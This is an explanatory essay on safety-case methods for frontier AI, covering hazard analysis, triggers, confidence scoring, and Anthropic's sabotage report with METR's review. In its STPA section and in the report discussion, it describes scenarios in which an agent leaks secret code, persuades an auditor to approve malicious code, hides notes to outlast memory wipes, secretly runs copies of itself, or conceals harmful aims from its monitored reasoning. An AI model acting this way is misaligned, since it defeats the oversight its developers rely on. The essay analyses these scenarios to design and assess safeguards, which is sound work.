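System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a complex system can become unsafe even if none of its parts breaks. The engineer Nancy Leveson, who developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distrusts failure probabilities for software and organisations. Engineers can count how often valves fail as they wear out, but software doesn't wear out. Leveson argues that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers specified but they specified the wrong thing. People's mistakes depend heavily on the pressures and information around them, so an error rate from one workplace may not apply to another. Accidents can also arise from interactions between components that are all working properly, and a fault tree that covers only component failures leaves these out.

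Her argument is strongest against probabilities that analysts assign in advance to causes such as commercial pressure, and weaker against rates that someone can measure. A classifier that misses one in 20 planted cases has a 5% miss rate for cases of that kind, whatever the reason for the misses.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a scenario from an earlier sketch of an AI safety case. In the scenario, an AI company lets a language-model agent run experiments on secret code without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The company fears that the agent, which can edit files and browse the web, will send the code to outsiders. A weaker but trusted model and a human auditor check the agent's work, and a "blue team" of developers runs these safeguards.

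The analysis has four stages. In the first, the analyst lists losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome the people concerned want to avoid, such as the theft of intellectual property. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Mylius works from a list of 18 hazards, one of which is that the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the agent must not transmit such data.

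Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of which people, teams and programs can give orders, to whom, and what information comes back. In the third stage, the analyst asks whether each order could cause a hazard if it is not given, or if it is given wrongly, at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. The table applies these questions to the blue team's order to shut the agent down.

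| Problem with the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Data leaks and the agent keeps running |
| The team gives it wrongly | The agent stops although nothing has leaked |
| It comes at the wrong time | The team delays after the agent has tried to leak data |
| It lasts too long | The agent stays off well after the team has solved the problem |

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each of these might happen. Mylius suggests that the team might delay because managers want the research finished, the team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and security staff lack the authority to overrule anyone. In another scenario, the agent persuades the auditor that malicious code is harmless, and the auditor approves it. This requires that the agent can communicate with the auditor and that the auditor is open to persuasion. In a third, the agent hides notes in files it is allowed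 to edit, so it can still follow a plan after the software around it has wiped its memory, even though the memory wipe and the file permissions both work as designed.

Each scenario suggests a remedy, such as rotating auditors or giving security staff the power to stop a run. An ordinary fault tree could include all of these causes, but only if its author thought of them, and the four questions make that more likely.

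Mylius argues that STPA can find causes that unstructured workshops would miss. His demonstration makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because no second group analysed the same system with another method. He compares his results with the original sketch, which was never meant to be exhaustive. He also assumes that a developer has already produced the starting list of 18 hazards by modelling threats, and the later stages of STPA won't necessarily reveal any hazards missing from that list.

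The best evidence he cites on how much work STPA takes comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of a service. They found defects and concluded that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but they made that judgement in hindsight, and it concerns outages rather than harm to people. A larger analysis can become unwieldy, since two dozen orders already produce 96 questions. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so staff need another way to decide which to deal with first.

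### Bow-ties and risk matrices

A bow-tie diagram shows one hazardous event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst draws barriers across the lines that connect the causes and consequences to the event. The left half is a simplified fault tree and the right half a simplified event tree, usually without numbers.

Suppose the event is that an agent gets internet access it shouldn't have. The causes might be a wrong setting, a flaw in the sandbox or a stolen password. A second person who checks the settings is a barrier against only the first cause. The right side of the diagram shows what the agent might then do, such as break into another company or publish secret code. A monitor and an emergency stop are barriers against both. If the monitor goes down for maintenance, staff can see at once that only the emergency stop is left, and that nobody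 may know when to use it.

Bow-tie diagrams can make barriers look more independent than they are. The sandbox and the monitor appear on opposite sides of the diagram, but if both read the same configuration file, one wrong line can disable both. Analysts can reduce this problem by writing under each barrier what it depends on and who maintains it.

To decide which hazards matter most, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by its likelihood and severity. Tony Cox, a risk analyst, proved in 2008 that such a grid can put risks in the wrong order. In one of his examples, probability *p* and damage *c* both run from 0 to 1, and the grid divides each at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5, "high" if both are above it, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose that the more damaging risks are also the less likely ones, so that

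p = 0.75 − c

A medium risk then has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its expected damage, *p* × *c*, is less than 0.125. A low risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, and its expected damage is between 0.125 and about 0.141. Every low risk therefore has higher expected damage than every medium one, and ranking them at random would be more accurate than ranking them by these labels.

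Frontier AI risks probably follow a similar pattern, because the worst outcomes tend to be the least likely. A developer may reasonably care more about catastrophes than expected damage implies, but the matrix doesn't reflect that priority either, since it rates a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same, as medium. The matrix is better suited to administrative decisions, such as which risks need a senior manager's approval, than to ranking risks.

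### From an assumption to an operating limit

Once staff know what could go wrong, they can turn the assumptions behind a safety case into rules for daily work. The table shows how this might work for an invented assumption about response times.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Staff stop a misbehaving agent within an hour of an alert |
| Operating limit | No agent has internet access unless two trained people are on shift |
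| Indicator | Minutes from alert to stop, in drills and real cases |
| Trigger | Any response that takes more than 45 minutes, or only one person on shift |
| Required action | Cut off internet access now and restore it after a successful drill |

The trigger is set below one hour so that staff can act before the assumption fails. Because the action is decided in advance, they also don't have to argue with whoever wants the run to continue. Nuclear plants have long worked this way. If an emergency generator is out of service, for example, the operator has a set time to repair it before the reactor must shut down.

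A trigger can be too sensitive. If 5% of normal responses take more than 45 minutes and the team handles 20 alerts a month, it will have to cut off internet access about once a month even if its performance has not declined. Staff may then look for ways around the rule. The developer could instead require two slow responses in a month, but it would then take longer to notice a real decline.

Anthropic (2025) included a list of triggers in its pilot report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The report assesses the risk that the model takes harmful actions on its own that later contribute to a catastrophe. It ends with a table of claims on which the argument relies, each with a circumstance that would call it into doubt. Four of them are:

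| The argument relies on | Circumstance that would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| Many forms of monitoring | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility into a relevant use of the model |
| Gradual progress | A new model has at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning as its predecessor |
| Tests that can detect a capacity for deception | A new method cuts the model's failure rate on a sabotage test by more than half |
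| Human involvement in critical safety work | The model does nearly all the important work in one area and no expert reviews it closely |

Staff can check the limit of 25 people, or the fivefold increase, mostly by counting. Anthropic doesn't derive the 25, and 15 or 40 might be just as defensible. But a fixed number prevents a gradual decline in which each small loss of reviewers seems harmless. The human involvement condition is harder to apply because someone has to judge which work is important and how closely experts review it.

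The actions are less definite than the triggers. They call for further investigation, and Anthropic expects some of them to require a full revision and new approval of the report. The table gives no deadline and doesn't specify whether the company would restrict the model in the meantime. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is stricter on this point, giving its developer one month to reduce the risk.

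Anthropic applied its conditions to its own newer models and concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The conditions therefore worked as intended, but the result also shows how quickly such a report goes out of date, since two of Anthropic's models were already outside its scope at publication.

### Keeping the case current

Engineers call a safety case updated in this way a dynamic safety case, a term coined by Denney, Pai and Habli. Developers of self-driving cars broadly accept the need for one, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). Before release, they must rely on assumptions about the world. A safety performance indicator tests one of these assumptions against what happens on the road. Suppose the designers assume that a pedestrian steps out without warning once every 10,000 kilometres, but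 the cars record it every 2,000. The safety case then underestimates how dangerous the roads are, even if the cars are driving exactly as designed.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes later work by Denney and colleagues that updates probabilities automatically. The method revises the original estimates using counts from operation, then uses the model of the system's safeguards to recalculate the results that depend on them. For example, a developer might assume that a monitor misses 1% of problems and give this assumption the same weight as one observed miss in 100 trials. If the monitor then misses three of the next 100 planted cases, the miss rate in the safety case becomes (1 + 3)/(100 + 100), or 2%.

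The 2026 paper instead uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In the usual version, after *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it,

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

After two successful drills and no failures, belief is 0.5 and uncertainty is 0.5. After 18 successes, belief is 0.9 and uncertainty is 0.1. A simple success rate would be 100% in both cases, so a manager couldn't tell from it how little evidence there is in the first case. Neither method helps when there is nothing to count, as with the claim that the list of hazards is complete.

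Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) want developers to maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. They criticise most published work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not simply because it didn't crash in testing. An AI developer would likewise have to record why it chose its training data and methods, and keep checking those reasons after release.

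Hazard logs and risk owners, both ordinary management tools, would help. A hazard log lists every known hazard and what staff have done about it. A risk owner is a person who decides whether to accept the residual risk or reduce it further. In one example, the developer can't remove all knowledge of dangerous weapons from the training data, so it adds refusal training and then further safeguards. The owner might tolerate the model becoming more inclined to flatter its users as a side effect of refusal training. Naming an owner makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is dealing with the risk, though it doesn't reduce the risk itself.

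Feakins and colleagues are right that a test shortly before release can't replace a record of earlier decisions. But the evidence in their example argument comes from general research on various models, so the example shows how a lifelong safety case is laid out without showing that one works. They also don't explain what retiring an AI model would involve, which is especially unclear if its weights have been published.

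Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and corrected it three days later. One change made clear that testers had attacked a key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. Readers of the first version might have trusted the monitoring too much, and the dated list of changes lets them see what to reconsider.

Regular reviews, such as OpenAI's six-monthly reassessments, are a useful backstop. If an assumption fails unnoticed at a random time and only the six-monthly review would reveal it, the safety case will be wrong for three months on average. The same calculation applies to a hidden fault in a shutdown valve. An indicator checked weekly would reduce the average to half a week, but only for assumptions that someone has thought to measure.

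### Reviewing doubts and scoring confidence

Reviewers can test the reasoning by looking for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step in the argument if true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used the Assurance 2.0 method to look for defeaters in the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues.

They focus on one claim, that if criminals invent a new kind of AI-assisted attack, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. For this to happen, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must update the safety case within the next five, and the developer must take the model offline within one more day. One defeater is that new kinds of attack have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks. Another is that managers under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure.

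Reviewers investigate each defeater and either refute or confirm it. Until they do, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the claim that the system is safe. This strict rule prevents a developer from outweighing one serious doubt with a lot of evidence about something else. The developer may accept a minor doubt that it can't remove if it first assesses the risk. That risk is difficult to assess for attacks nobody has invented yet. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the template handles such attacks by monitoring for them, even though the doubt is about whether monitoring will work.

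They then tried to express confidence in the claim as a probability. The argument has seven parts, made up of the three steps, the reliability of the evidence for each step, and the assumption that together the steps are enough. With invented confidences between 0.6 and 0.9, the product is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

To have 95% confidence in the whole claim, reviewers would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. These seven parts are only a fragment of one safety case, and a full argument might have dozens.

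Multiplication assumes that the parts are independent, which is doubtful if the same small team does all three jobs. A more cautious method adds up the doubts. The total confidence is then at least

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇)

where each *d* is the probability that one part is wrong. Barrett and colleagues describe this method as assuming independence too, but the bound holds however the parts depend on one another. In the example the doubts add up to 1.5, so the bound is zero and therefore of no use. With a doubt of 0.7% in each part, it is again about 95%.

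Under both methods, a developer that spells out a hidden assumption lowers its calculated confidence, because it adds a part to the argument, even though the argument has improved. Barrett and colleagues mention separate lines of evidence as one way to reach higher confidence. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, and either would be enough, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. However, it is hard to find two independent arguments about the same model.

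Barrett and colleagues estimated the input probabilities by asking 50 copies of a language model to act as experts and revise their answers over up to five rounds. The model gave most of the doubts about the cyber template a 62–73% chance of being true. The answers varied little when the researchers repeated the process, but this consistency doesn't show that they are accurate, since 50 copies of one model probably share the same mistakes. The method did better than human forecasters on a selected set of questions, but it may not do as well on doubts about a safety case.

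Scores may be more useful for deciding what to investigate next. Barrett and colleagues rate each doubt by how likely it is to be true, how much refuting it would raise confidence, and how much work that would take. In their invented example, slow detection of new attacks scores 1.38 and commercial pressure scores 0.85, so the team would start with slow detection. A team could get the order wrong and still investigate both, so a rough score does less harm here than in a release decision.

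### Anthropic's sabotage report and METR's review

Anthropic's pilot report, a mostly qualitative assessment, took about six months, according to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). The team spent most of that time asking staff who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and whether anyone would receive an urgent alert. They found, for instance, a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that affected two or three routes to harm. In a purely quantitative analysis, the team could have assigned a probability to that safeguard without discovering that it was faulty.

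The team had planned to argue separately that the model was incapable of serious sabotage, that it did not intend it, and that the company would stop it in time. None of these arguments was strong enough alone. Bowman says that current models could already do "quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The team therefore described nine pathways to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or influencing government decisions, and combined the evidence for each pathway separately.

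In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". They gave no probability because Anthropic's staff didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on one. They called the document a risk report because it didn't argue that the risk had met a limit set in advance. The report is candid, but "very low" could mean one in 1,000 to one reader and one in ten million to another. Publishing the range of estimates would have shown how much staff disagreed without endorsing a single number.

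For each pathway, Anthropic rated the factors that reduce the risk as strong, moderate or weak. For example, it listed two moderate factors and three weak ones against the possibility that the model secretly runs copies of itself on company computers. The report has no rule for combining these ratings. Five factors could greatly reduce the risk if they were independent, but several depend partly on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. If it doesn't, those factors may all weaken together, which would be a common-cause failure.

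This was close to the main objection in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR thought that a model might learn to pursue harmful aims without writing about them, especially if training had discouraged it from writing about them. At first Anthropic told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised the report. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of experience with earlier models and this model's limited abilities.

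An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant problems, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some problems in the final version were new, so these counts don't measure improvement exactly. The correction about training is stronger evidence that the review was useful, because it changed a claim the safety argument depended on. METR also had limited access. It couldn't verify some of Anthropic's estimates of computing power, and it interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers.

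Anthropic has since committed to writing such reports for all models that advance the frontier, and its *Risk Report* (February 2026) again covers sabotage. The timing is still a problem. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 but published its report on the model in late October, too late to inform the release, though the company's policy didn't yet require such a report for this model. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety documentation for decisions during training, and a six-month process is too slow to support those decisions. To do this in time, developers would have to reuse most of the argument from one training run to the next and review only what had changed.

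### Paper safety

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official Nimrod Review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Feakins and colleagues cite the review when discussing "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes.

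AI developers have strong incentives to believe that their models are safe enough to sell. Barrett and colleagues warn that this can influence the evidence as well as the argument. For example, a team might choose an unusually difficult test for dangerous abilities and then take the model's failure as reassurance. Using numbers doesn't prevent this. British offshore analysts sometimes refined their calculations until the result passed. But a reader can at least recalculate a result with a different input, while it is harder to find where a long verbal argument became too optimistic.

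Outside reviewers are one remedy, because they have no stake in the first answer. Barrett and colleagues propose that work be criticised first by the team itself, then by colleagues who didn't help write it, and finally by outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system which found that it could launch by accident. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe. Outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case and Anthropic's sabotage report also found weaknesses that the developers had missed or understated. But reviewers depend on the developer for information, and they can't stop a release unless a regulator or the developer gives them that power.

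Fixed triggers limit a different bias, the temptation to reinterpret bad news when it arrives. If a company has publicly promised to investigate when fewer than 25 people can observe a model, it can't easily decide later that 18 is enough. It can still change the rule, but a dated list of changes, with reasons, would at least make that visible.

Developers can also score only the parts of an argument for which they have records. In the example of the seven-day shutdown, 30 successful drills out of 30 would support a failure rate below about 10% for switching the model off. The developer may have no comparable record for detecting a new kind of attack, so it would describe that evidence in words and rate it weak. It shouldn't average the ratings, because a high average can hide a weak step. If two steps score nine out of ten and detection scores two, the average is nearly seven, but a developer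 that doesn't detect the attack has no reason to start the shutdown.
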